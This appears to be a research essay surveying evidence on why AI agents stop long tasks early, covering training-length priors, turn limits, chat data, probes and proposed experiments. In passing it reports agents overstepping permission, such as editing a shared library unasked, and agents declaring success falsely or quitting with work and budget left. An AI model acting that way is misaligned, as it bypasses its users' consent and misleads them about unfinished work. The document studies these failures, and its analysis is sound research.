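| Suspected cause | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Length penalty | A copy trained without the penalty stops just as early |
| Training without compaction | Stops stay at the same length when the context window grows or shrinks |
| Many chances to stop | The stop hazard on unfinished work climbs with length instead of staying flat |
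| Notes that declare the work done | Agents stop just as early when the notes make no such claim |
| Training against loops | Agents stop as often in long runs of varied work as in repetitive ones |
| Narrative completion | Agents stop no more often after a milestone or summary than at other points with the same work left |
| Partial grading | Agents skip easily checked parts as often as parts that are hard to check |
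| Mostly short training examples | Copies trained on short and long examples stop equally often at the same point in the same task |

Several causes may operate at once, and they may differ between settings. One user reported the opposite tendency in Opus 4.6. A chatbot had proposed a plan and asked for approval, and when the user replied "bye for now I'm busy", it took this as permission and went ahead. A colleague's agent found that a software library lacked a feature, so it copied the library, changed the shared version without asking and reinstalled it. Overstepping permission differs from working past the point of usefulness, but a general tendency to stop would not explain what these agents did.

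### Why complaints from users cannot settle it

The software around a model changes too, and a user may not be able to tell. In early 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained that it had become lazy. Nolan reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 sessions. The GitHub user benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, gives figures from 6,852 sessions. They include a log from a script that refused the agent's stops when its message contained phrases such as "good stopping point". The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. It classed 18 of these as premature stopping and 4 as excuses about the length of the session. (The five published categories add up to only 149.)

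The zero before 8 March means little, because the script's author added each phrase in response to an incident. The user had also gone from running at most three sessions at a time to sometimes running ten or more. Benvanik linked the decline to shallower reasoning. Claude Code had started hiding its reasoning from users that same week, but Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display.

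Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three product changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and normally at most 100 in its final response. Of the three, only the lower effort setting could have caused any of the 173 refused stops, because the log of those stops ends on 25 March.

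So an evaluator who compared when the model stopped in February and in March might have blamed its training for a difference caused by a change in its settings. Any test of episode length has to keep the model version, reasoning effort, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and harness the same.

### Same task, longer history

The most direct test is to give an agent the same task after histories of different lengths. The files, test results and notes are identical, and only the number of earlier turns differs. The researcher replays each history to estimate the stop hazard, which is the chance that the agent stops on its next turn.

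Suppose that this gives the following (invented) results:

| State of the task | Stops after 10 turns | Stops after 40 turns | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished | 4% | 14% | +1.36 |
| Finished | 70% | 78% | +0.42 |

The odds of stopping are the probability of stopping divided by the probability of continuing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. This scale is useful because a rise from 4% to 14% more than triples the probability, while a rise from 70% to 78% barely changes it. For the unfinished task, the effect of the longer history is

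ln(0.14 / 0.86) − ln(0.04 / 0.96) = −1.82 + 3.18 = 1.36,

and for the finished task it is

ln(0.78 / 0.22) − ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 1.27 − 0.85 = 0.42.

The longer history multiplies the odds of stopping by 3.9 on the unfinished task and by only 1.5 on the finished one, although the increases in percentage points are similar, at 10 and 8. The effect on unfinished work is also the more harmful one. If each group's chance of stopping per turn stayed constant for another 20 turns, 44% of the agents with the short history would still be working on the unfinished task, compared with 5% of those with the long history.

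The researcher has to calculate the effect of length separately for finished and unfinished tasks, because longer histories more often end in a finished task. Suppose that 10% of the short histories and 50% of the long ones do. Pooling finished and unfinished tasks then gives stop rates of 10.6% for short histories and 46% for long ones. That is a difference of 1.97 in log-odds, which is larger than the true effect in either group.

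Small samples are a problem too. With 100 replays of each history, the 95% interval for the effect on the unfinished task runs from about 0.2 to 2.5, and the interval for the finished task includes zero. Showing reliably that the two effects differ would take about 400 replays of each history. The researcher would also need many different tasks, since replaying one history measures the effect only for that history.

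The main difficulty is that lengthening a history also changes its content. Extra failed attempts are evidence that the task is hard, and extra irrelevant turns may look like an agent going in circles. A long history could also make the model misread the state of the task, which would be a failure of ability. A partial remedy is to ask a copy of the agent at each point whether the task is finished, and to compare only histories where it answers correctly.

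The length of a history can also be measured in turns or in tokens. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, separated the two when measuring how success falls as tasks need more steps. Models received a series of instructions one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in a single turn. Success fell fastest with the shortened history, where its log-odds dropped by 0.69 each time the number of steps doubled, compared with 0.44 with the full history and 0.40 with a single turn. Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the text. But shortening the history also removed the models' own earlier working. Shortening histories in a test of stopping would create the same problem, because losing information the agent needed might also change when it stops.

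Nobody appears to have published this test for stop decisions. It could show that a longer history makes an agent stop, but not that the length of its training examples is the reason.

### When a bigger task makes an agent quit sooner

Another experiment changed the amount of work instead, by varying how many type errors (places where a program uses the wrong kind of value) a model had to fix. The experimenters asked Qwen3-Coder-30B to add a file to a small program, write a script that blocks any commit (a saved change) while type errors remain, fix the errors and commit the result. The program had 10, 51 or 258 errors, and the model attempted the task 100 times at each error count.

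| Type errors | Runs that quit without committing | Of these, runs with no edits | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

The agent quit sooner when it had more work left, which a habit of stopping after a certain number of turns does not explain. Such a habit would make it quit at about the same step in every row, or later where there was more to do. In a typical case, the agent saw its script block the commit, treated that as proof that the script worked, and declared success.

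A subtler length prior is still possible. A model that has mostly seen short runs might infer from the error count that the job would take far longer than usual, and give up immediately. The experimenters found no sign that the model they tested estimated the work, but it writes no reasoning before it acts, so they had little evidence to examine.

Quitting also depended on what the model was told would earn credit. With 258 errors, only 1 in 100 runs began a repair and checked it when the experimenters said that only a complete repair would earn credit, compared with 41 in 100 when they said that each error fixed would earn credit. None of these runs finished the repair, and 18 were still repairing when they reached the limit of 100 steps. If only a complete repair counts and the job won't fit within the limit, quitting at step 17 wastes less effort than quitting at step 100. So some of the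 early stops may have been reasonable, although the model had no way of knowing that when it quit.

### An announced limit and a real one

A researcher can also state one limit in the prompt and enforce another, to separate an agent's response to instructions from its own habits. If the agent stops at a different point when the stated limit changes, it is following the prompt. If it stops at the same point, either it has a habitual length or the task takes that long. The enforced limit should make no difference until the agent reaches it. If it affects the agent earlier, the agent is getting the information from somewhere other than the prompt, such as a counter in the tool results.

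In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran much of this test on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They removed the benchmarks' own time limits and told agents to work for a full period, such as 20 minutes. Each agent tried each task three times with different requested periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. All three runs had the same hidden cut-off, at twice the longest requested period, so only the requested period varied.

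| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Typical error | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1-fold |

Fable ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, typically after 30% of the requested time. It mostly took as long as the task needed, which is sensible for a question with one answer but could look like a preferred length. On the five benchmarks with open-ended tasks, the requested time had much more effect, and Fable worked about 8.5 times as long when asked to work 16 times as long. On one optimisation problem, it stopped well short every time, but it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150, which an agent with a fixed preferred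 length would not do.

The differences come mainly from the models. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in OpenAI's harness and Astra in Anthropic's, the gap between the two models barely changed.

Working time can be a misleading measure of persistence, because an agent can fill the time without making progress. Among 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks other than plain questions, the agent was still making progress near the end in 11, was rechecking earlier work in 24, and had put itself to sleep in 14. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, asking for the longest working time produced the same score as asking for the shortest. However, on one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

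This test can't show how long an agent would work when the prompt states no time, which is when a length prior would have the most influence. An agent might follow a requested duration closely and still stop at a habitual length when the prompt gives none.

### Whether agents can judge their time and budget

An agent with no length prior would still stop at the wrong moment if it misjudged how much work was left. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the same agents to forecast how long each task would take, then timed separate runs with no requested duration. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. For each agent, 63–83% of forecasts were too high. Astra followed requested times closely even though its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9, so keeping to a given time is evidently a separate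 skill from knowing how long a task needs.

Agents judged elapsed time well only when they could look it up. Given the full record of a finished run, Sol typically estimated its length to within 7%. After Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other clues, Sol was wrong by a factor of 5.4, and Fable and Astra by about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short questions. Anyone who lengthens a history to test its effect on stopping should therefore also check the timestamps, because an agent may be responding to them rather than to the number of turns.

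In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded runs by five models on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse. To test the models' judgment in the middle of a run, they replayed each run up to every turn and asked the same model to estimate, as a range, how many more resources it would need, or to say that success was now impossible. The resources were mostly tokens, but in the warehouse they also included money, time and storage space.

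In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. On runs that later failed, they predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their predictions of success dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Task performance correlated only weakly with how well the models judged the budget.

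The two studies found opposite errors, but they measured different things. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked before a task began how many minutes the whole task would take. Lin and colleagues asked partway through what it would take to finish. An agent that overestimates a task at the start might give up too easily, while one that underestimates how much remains to be done will persist with a hopeless task. Either error would cause badly timed stops even if the agent had no length prior.

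Some of this poor judgment is easy to correct. Fine-tuning on puzzle runs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. Estimating the resources a run still needed was harder. After further reinforcement learning, the model's ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Even with untrained judgments, ending a run as soon as the model judged success impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

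A researcher could use such forecasts to refine the same-state test by comparing histories of different lengths that lead to the same estimate of remaining work. But this comparison might hide part of the length prior's effect. If a model forecasts a short task because its training examples were short, the prior acts partly through the forecast, and holding the forecast fixed would remove that part.

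### Making a stopped agent continue

Refusing an agent's stop and asking for more work shows whether the agent stopped early, but not why. Zheng and colleagues could only approximate this by comparing stopped runs with similar runs that continued. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) did it directly in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*. They gave two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 41 hard security tasks scored out of 16, with up to 2,000 turns for each. Under the usual no-tool-call rule, the agent chose to stop in 97% and 93% of runs, respectively. In separate runs, the harness answered every such stop with a fixed message asking for more work, and compacted the context when the window was nearly full.

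Average scores rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. Individual runs also gained points after their first stop, so the difference does not come only from comparing separate runs. Many of the first stops were too early for a user who values the extra points more than the extra turns.

DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 points between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Over the same period, the share of turns in which it tried to stop rose from 1% to 42%. This rise is evidence against a constant 1% error rate, but it does not establish a length prior, because the value of continuing fell at the same time. The model may also have copied its earlier refused attempts to stop, which stayed in its history.

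Compaction shortened the history but left the agent's files unchanged, which comes close to the same-state test. Among the restarted histories that contained another attempt to stop, DeepSeek worked for an average of 116 turns before that attempt when the summary described none of the remaining goals as impossible, and 66 turns when it described any as impossible. MiMo's averages were 109 and 81 turns. This delay suggests that the visible history matters more than the total number of turns taken, although compaction also removed the earlier refused stops from the history.

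The gap between the summaries fits Greenblatt's suspicion about notes, but it could also arise because agents write "impossible" more often on harder tasks. Kang and colleagues therefore told the model to record such judgments in its summaries as unproven. They also made the harness compact the history whenever attempts to stop became frequent. On the 21 tasks where they tested both changes together, DeepSeek averaged 6.65 points, compared with 6.14 without the new wording, so the notes seem to affect performance. That comparison measured only scores, so it is less clear whether the new wording also delayed the stops.

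The request to continue is a confound because the agent learns from it that someone considers the work unfinished, which might help even an agent that was not about to stop. A fairer comparison would include agents that were still working when they received the same message at the same turn.

Some evaluations continue stopped runs, which can hide how often agents stop. On the PostTrainBench leaderboard, for example, someone prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). The same work describes two research projects that agents ended with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. The method of continuing a run can also affect its score. In *EdgeBench* (2026), where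 the harness blocks stops by default, giving the agent an explicit goal to keep active or running it in repeated loops often raised scores further, but not for every task and model.

### Training copies at different turn limits

Only an experiment that varies the training can show that the length of training episodes causes agents to stop. In the simplest version, researchers train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same rewards but different turn limits, then compare how often the copies stop when given the same record of an unfinished task.

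Even this would not isolate length completely. A copy with a low limit never practises the later stages of long tasks, so it may stop because it does not know how to continue. The experiment by Dang and colleagues had the same problem. The copy also earns no reward on tasks that need more turns than its limit allows.

A cleaner experiment would change the number of turns in training without changing the skills learned. For example, the environment could return a file in one piece to one copy of the model and in four pieces to another. Both copies would solve the same problems with the same information, but one would train on runs several times as long. The researcher would then test both in the same ordinary environment. If the copy trained on short runs stopped more often on the same unfinished task, a difference in knowledge would be unlikely to explain it.

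Researchers have trained agents at different turn limits, but no one appears to have run the cleaner experiment of changing the number of turns while holding the skills constant.

### Looking for remaining length inside the model

A length prior would be more plausible if models internally represented how long their output should be. Researchers can look for this in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They train a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the output's length. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information.

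Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained probes to predict the length of single responses from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before the model had written anything, the probe's average error on ordinary questions was 57–88% of the error from always guessing the typical length. On school mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, it was off by an average of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the constant guess. When a small Qwen model wrote "Wait", which often marks the start of a correction, the predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens, whereas it fell by about one at comparable points elsewhere.

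Merzouk and colleagues then changed the activations. Pushing them in the direction that the probe associated with longer responses raised Llama's average length on the mathematics problems from 227 tokens to 283. Pushing them the other way cut it to 155. They did not try pushing in random directions, so the effect may not be specific to length. The result also does not prove that the model uses this length estimate when it runs normally.

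Models also seem to have access to elapsed length. *LARFT* (2026) reports that probes can read the length of a finished response from a model's early layers, and interprets this as a running count. A model with such a count could use it to stop at a length familiar from training.

However, remaining length usually reflects remaining work. A model that predicts three more steps in a calculation also predicts more text, whatever the length of its training examples. Much of the information is in the prompt. A simple statistical model that used only the prompt's wording and length achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the constant guess. Merzouk and colleagues also excluded responses that had not ended within 1,024 tokens, and they studied single responses, not agents' runs.

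A more informative test for agents would combine the probe with the training experiment. The researcher would give the same unfinished history to copies trained on short and long runs, then use the probe to estimate from each copy's activations how many turns are left. Suppose the estimate was lower for the copy trained on short runs, and shifting that copy's activations towards a longer run made it stop less often without changing its judgment of whether the task was finished. That would be strong evidence of a length prior. No published work appears to have tried this with agents.

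## Checking what pretraining text and chat data contribute

Most of the text a language model learns from is unrelated to agents and consists of documents and of chats in which the model answers a user. Researchers have shown in controlled experiments that the length of training examples affects the length of a model's outputs, but not whether it also affects when an agent stops, hours into a task.

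### How a model learns where text ends

A model learns to predict the end token the same way it learns to predict any other token. At each position, training raises the probability of the token that came next, so the end token's probability goes up where a document ended and down everywhere else.

Suppose that a certain context appears in 100 training documents, of which 3 end there and 97 continue. If the model gives the end token a probability of p, its total loss from this choice is

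−3 ln p − 97 ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = 3/100. The model therefore learns how often texts end in that context, which is the stop hazard of the training data at that point.

Long contexts almost never repeat exactly, so in practice the model relies on similar ones. They may be similar in content, since texts often end after a sign-off and rarely in the middle of a sentence. Narrative completion, a suggested cause of early stopping, would work this way. They may also be similar in position, if the model tracks how much it has written. Only a dependence on position would make the model more likely to stop at a particular length regardless of what it had written.

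Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) note in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that early statistical models of speech usually had no end token. Language researchers began to insist on end tokens in the late 1990s, because a model needs one to spread its probability properly over texts of different lengths.

### What splitting and packing do to the endings

Developers train on sequences with a maximum length, so they split long documents and often pack several short ones into a single sequence. Both practices can change where endings appear in the training sequences. With a maximum of 2,048 tokens, for example, a 5,000-token document becomes three pieces. The first two have no ending, and the third ends after 904 tokens, so a late ending appears as an early one. If the developer keeps only the first piece, as Dang and colleagues did with agent runs, the document's ending is missing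 from the training data.

Packing does less harm if every document keeps its end token. Without those tokens, the model learns that one text continues into the next, unrelated one.

The same issue arises with conversations and agent runs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) split any conversation longer than 2,048 tokens into several when they fine-tuned a model on *WildChat*, their public collection of ChatGPT conversations. *KLong* (2026) cuts agent runs that are too long for the model's context window into overlapping pieces and repeats the task description at the start of each one. Only the last piece can contain the agent's final stop, and that piece leaves out much of the earlier history, so a stop after a very long run looks like a stop after one window of text.

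Maximum lengths still vary widely. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) sets the maximum at 16,384 tokens for command-line agents, while *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a general-purpose model, sets it at 256,000 and keeps successive tool calls together as complete runs.

How the developer averages the loss matters too. Suppose that two training replies are alike for their first 100 tokens, after which one ends and the other continues to 10,000. If every token counts equally, the loss is smallest when the model gives the end token a probability of 50% at that point. But if the developer first averages the loss within each reply, a token in the short reply counts 100 times as much as one in the long reply. The best probability of ending is then

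(1/100) / (1/100 + 1/10,000) ≈ 99%.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *LongWriter* when training models to write very long texts. Averaging the loss by reply made the models worse at long outputs, so they gave every token equal weight. A developer could therefore bias a model towards short outputs without changing any training examples.

### Does output length follow training length?

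Three studies between 2020 and 2024 tested this directly. Newman and colleagues wanted to separate a network's ability to produce the right content from its ability to end in the right place. They trained some networks with end tokens and others without, then tested both on outputs longer than any in training. They blocked the end token and cut each output at the best place themselves, so that the networks did not determine where it ended.

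One task was to turn commands such as "walk left twice" into lists of up to 48 actions. Newman and colleagues trained models on lists up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. The models were LSTMs, an older type of network, and transformers, the type behind current language models. The table shows the share of lists that were entirely correct.

| Longest training list and network | Trained with end tokens, chooses its own ending | Trained with end tokens, ending imposed | Trained without end tokens, ending imposed |
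|---|---|---|---|
| 22 actions, LSTM | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| 22 actions, transformer | 0% | 53% | 58% |
| 40 actions, LSTM | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| 40 actions, transformer | 0% | 97% | 100% |

The transformer trained on lists of up to 40 actions could produce nearly all the longer lists, but it got none right when it had to decide where to end them. An evaluator who saw only the 0% score would have concluded that it could not produce longer lists.

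Training with end tokens could also make the content less accurate. Newman and colleagues tested LSTMs on closing brackets in the right order, using sequences about ten times as long as those in training. The networks trained with end tokens scored 60–68%, compared with 86–98% for those trained without them. A network trained without end tokens never stops on its own, but a simple classifier that read its internal state identified where a long bracket sequence was allowed to end with 92–100% accuracy.

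The results were weaker for ordinary language. In translation from German to English, training without end tokens gave no consistent benefit, perhaps because sentences contain many other clues to their length. Imposing the best ending still added 2.9 to 5.2 points (on a 100-point scale of similarity to a human translation) for sentences longer than those in training, but only 0.5 to 1.2 points for sentences of familiar length.

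Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, found that transformers do worse on inputs either shorter or longer than their training examples. They trained models to edit strings of 11 to 15 characters. The model trained to copy its input was right on all new strings of that length, 63% of shorter strings, and none of those with 16 to 20 characters. They also trained separate English–Czech translation models on sentences from different length ranges. The models trained on short sentences wrote translations that were too short, while the one trained on sentences of 71 to 80 tokens wrote translations of very short sentences that were up to ten times too long.

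Variš and Bojar tested whether the models failed because they had seen only short sentences and never learned to handle long ones. They joined unrelated short sentences into training examples of 51 to 60 tokens. When the short sentences had 11 to 30 tokens each, the resulting models translated real long sentences about as well as one trained on such sentences. Results were clearly worse only when the short sentences had at most 10 tokens each. The joined examples taught the models nothing about the structure of long sentences, so much of the original failure must have come from length alone.

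Both studies used small networks trained from scratch on one task, often with a single narrow range of lengths. Bai and colleagues found that language models still have the problem, even though they see texts of every length in pretraining. They fine-tuned three copies of GLM-4-9B, a pretrained model with 9 billion parameters, on 180,000 chat examples after removing the longest replies. Then they asked each copy for articles of 500 to 4,000 words.

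| Longest reply kept | Share of examples kept | Longest output produced |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two training sets differ by about 3,400 examples, yet the longest output doubled. All three copies of the model had the same pretraining, which included much longer texts. The fine-tuning examples evidently mattered more than the pretraining documents for how much the model wrote when asked.

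Bai and colleagues then added 6,000 examples with replies of roughly 2,000 to 32,000 words. They produced these replies by having GPT-4o plan each text and write it in sections. The model's limit rose to between 10,000 and 20,000 words. Its score for matching the requested length rose from 0 to 80 out of 100 on requests for more than 4,000 words. The score stayed at 84 on requests for less than 500 words, so the model still wrote briefly when asked to.

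Long examples were not always enough. When Bai and colleagues instead used 6,000 long texts from pretraining data, paired with instructions that a model had written to fit them, the score on the longest requests stayed at 0. They attribute this to the poor quality of the web texts and to instructions that differed from real users' requests. A model seems to learn output length for a particular kind of request, so a long document helps little unless its instruction resembles the requests the model gets later.

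*Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) builds on the same explanation and estimates that replies of more than 2,000 words make up about 0.1% of chat fine-tuning data. The ceiling on output length applied to 2024 models and to single outputs. An agent that writes 200 words per turn for 500 turns produces 100,000 words without approaching it.

### Turning chat lengths into a hazard

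Chat data have a second length, the number of exchanges in a conversation (an exchange being a user's message and the reply). Zhao and colleagues collected about a million conversations, of which about 41% had more than one exchange and 3.7% had more than ten. The hazard at the first exchange is therefore 59%. From the second to the tenth, it averages

1 − (0.037 / 0.41)^(1/9) ≈ 23%.

The same calculation works for two other collections. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) gives figures for about 88,000 conversations that users chose to publish on the site ShareGPT. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) counts the exchanges in Tulu, an open dataset made for fine-tuning.

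| Collection | Hazard at the first exchange | Hazard afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 59% | 23% on average at exchanges 2–10 |
| ShareGPT | 28% | 21% at exchange 2, 16% on average at exchanges 3–5 |
| Tulu | 96% | about 40% at exchange 2 |

These collections differ so much that a model has no single chat length to learn. *Fixing It in Post* examines another open dataset, SmolTalk, which consists mostly of conversations with several exchanges. Chat lengths seem more stable among real users. WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations, and *Search Arena* (2025) found a similar spread of lengths in 24,000 chats with models that can search the web.

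In all three collections, the hazard (the chance that an ongoing conversation ends at the next exchange) falls after the first exchange, probably because people with quick questions leave first and those who remain have more to discuss. An agent that had absorbed this pattern would become less likely to stop as its run went on, not more likely to stop as it neared a familiar length. It would also stop far too early, with 96% of runs ending within ten turns at WildChat's rates.

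### Who ends a conversation

Agents don't reproduce these hazards, probably because the assistant never ends a conversation; the user does, by not writing again. The assistant ends only its own reply, in the same way whether the user then leaves or asks 50 more questions. A common form of fine-tuning, also used in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, computes the loss only on tokens that the model itself would produce. Those tokens don't include the user's departure, so the number of exchanges doesn't directly teach the model when to stop.

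Chat data teach a model when to hand control back to the user, which in a conversation without tools is after every output. Training on agent runs has to teach it to follow most outputs with another action instead. If an output without a tool call ends the run, an agent that briefly reverts to chat style will stop by accident.

Chat data may explain some of the accidental stops in the AutoLab runs, because announcing a next step or waiting for approval is normal in a chat. But a faulty tool format or a gap in the model's agent training could also cause these stops, and Zheng and colleagues did not trace the cause.

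Data from agent runs bear on stopping much more directly. In the training data for *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, each output contains reasoning followed by either one command or an action that ends the run. If such runs average ten turns, one output in ten ends the run, and the model learns from that frequency just as it learns from the frequency of end tokens.

### Rewards for a single reply

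After fine-tuning, developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning on people's preferences between replies. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that because the rewards in this training are usually based on a single reply, they favour an answer that looks complete over a question that would lead to a better answer later.

Their alternative scores a reply by what happens next. A second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few exchanges, and the reply's reward is the average score of the conversations that follow. The score of a conversation is

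R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + rating for engagement,

where λ sets the price of each token. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary model writes the whole function and adds steps that the user did not want. The retrained model first asks about the details. A reward for immediate helpfulness prefers the first reply, while the reward that looks ahead prefers the second.

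Wu and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B in this way. The version that learned from fresh conversations and pairwise comparisons solved 13.0% of coding problems, up from 9.3% for the original model, and 16.5% of mathematics problems, up from 11.0%. When the original model was instead told to ask questions, it solved 11.0% and 12.5%. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, people needed 10.4% less time with the retrained model than with the original.

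The retrained model also went back to the user for clarification more often. It did so on 53% of a separate set of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, and on 28% of questions that were already clear, compared with 10%.

This is fairly good evidence that the scope of a reward changes when a chat model hands work back. In a document-editing comparison that varied only the reward, a forward-looking reward improved the documents and made the conversations shorter and more engaging. But the counts of clarifying questions compare the retrained model with the original, so other parts of the training could have contributed to the difference. The retrained model also did better by handing work back sooner, with a question, so an early return to the user is not necessarily harmful.

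### Answering before the facts are in

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when a model answers too soon. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and summarising, and split each into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. Fifteen models scored 39% lower on average this way than with the full instruction. Giving them all the pieces in one message restored 95% of the original performance, so splitting the instructions had lost little information.

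On four of the six tasks, the models usually attempted a full answer in the first exchange, when most of the facts were still missing. On coding and mathematics the timing varied enough to compare:

| First full answer, as a share of the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

Part of this trend may come from how it was measured. A conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a correct first answer always came in the last exchange. That can't explain the rise across the other four rows, where the first answer must have been wrong and the final result was worse when that mistake came earlier. Laban and colleagues suggest that models build on the assumptions in their first attempt even after the user has contradicted them. Repeating all the facts at the end raised GPT-4o's score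 on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached with the full instruction.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models lose performance because they misread what the user wants, not because they are simply unreliable. They report that correcting for this misreading recovers much of the lost performance.

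Neither study varied the training, so neither shows that short chats caused the premature answers. These conversations also differ from agent runs because the user supplied the next fact whatever the model did. An agent has to fetch the next fact itself, and answering too soon usually ends the run. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) informally reports that a small agent sometimes gave up too early on vaguely worded tasks, but it does not test the cause.

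### From replies to hours of agent work

No published experiment appears to vary the length of chats or documents in training and measure when a tool-using agent stops. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning on agent runs, where length only partly explains when the agent stops.

Dang and colleagues, whose agents persisted longer after training on longer pieces of runs, also tested different ways of selecting the long runs. They started from a model trained on the first 8,000 tokens of every run and continued training on runs of up to 16,000 tokens. One version used the 75% of long runs whose later parts were most predictable to the first model, and another used the 75% whose later parts were least predictable. Completed runs averaged 10.7 turns in the first version and 12.2 in the second. The effect of training on longer runs also varied by task. The version trained on all runs up to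 16,000 tokens averaged 23.1 turns on a text-editor task, compared with 13.0 for the 8,000-token version, but 12.9 turns on repairing an old Fortran program, compared with 15.5. A fixed preference for longer runs would have increased the number of turns on both tasks.

The training method also matters. *TimeWarp* (2026) compares web agents trained by updating all the model's weights with agents trained by updating only a small set of added weights. The second group had shorter runs on average and succeeded less often.

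Later training can also undo what earlier training taught. Bai and colleagues raised the limit on output length at least fivefold by adding 6,000 long examples, which made up about 3% of their fine-tuning data. Another 250 steps of training on preferred and rejected replies raised the score for matching the longest requested lengths from 80 to 90. Reinforcement learning on agent tasks comes even later and rewards whole runs, so it could remove a habit learned from chats or replace it with one that reflects the turn limit used in that training.

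Researchers could test the effect of chat length directly by fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model on the same chat content, with each answer given in one long reply for the first copy and spread over several short exchanges for the second. They would then train both copies as agents with identical reinforcement learning, and compare their stop hazards on the same unfinished histories before and after that training. If the stop hazards differed before reinforcement learning but not after, chat length would matter little for the agents that companies deploy.

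## Choosing the turn limit in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually comes last in an agent's training, and the developer has to decide how many turns each practice run may take. With a low limit, runs take little compute and the reward comes soon after the actions that earned it, but the agent never practises long tasks. If the limit is high, a weak agent can spend most of a run on aimless actions, and it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which actions helped. Researchers have varied this limit directly, so its effects are better established than those of document or chat length. Changing the limit can change how long an agent works, although in some experiments it had little effect.

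### Training with limits of 5, 10 and 20 turns

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained web agents built on Gemma 3 12B, an open model. At each turn, the agent sees a web page and takes one action, such as clicking, typing, scrolling or stopping with an answer. The 750 training tasks and 62 test tasks came from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a content management system and a map. Most tasks take about six turns, and every agent could take up to 30 in the test.

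They trained separate agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 turns. In each of ten rounds, an agent attempted training tasks, and the model then learned to reproduce the actions in its successful runs. Training maximises the average over runs of

1(success) × Σ log π(a | h),

where π(a | h) is the probability that the model gives to action a after history h, and 1(success) is 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other. The sum covers every action in the run, including the stop. A success that ends at turn 4 therefore makes stopping there more likely, while a run that stopped at turn 4 and failed has no direct effect. Only successful runs that went past turn 4 push the stop hazard down at that point, and a limit of 5 leaves few of them. This is the same filter as in the earlier example of tasks needing 4, 8 and 16 turns.

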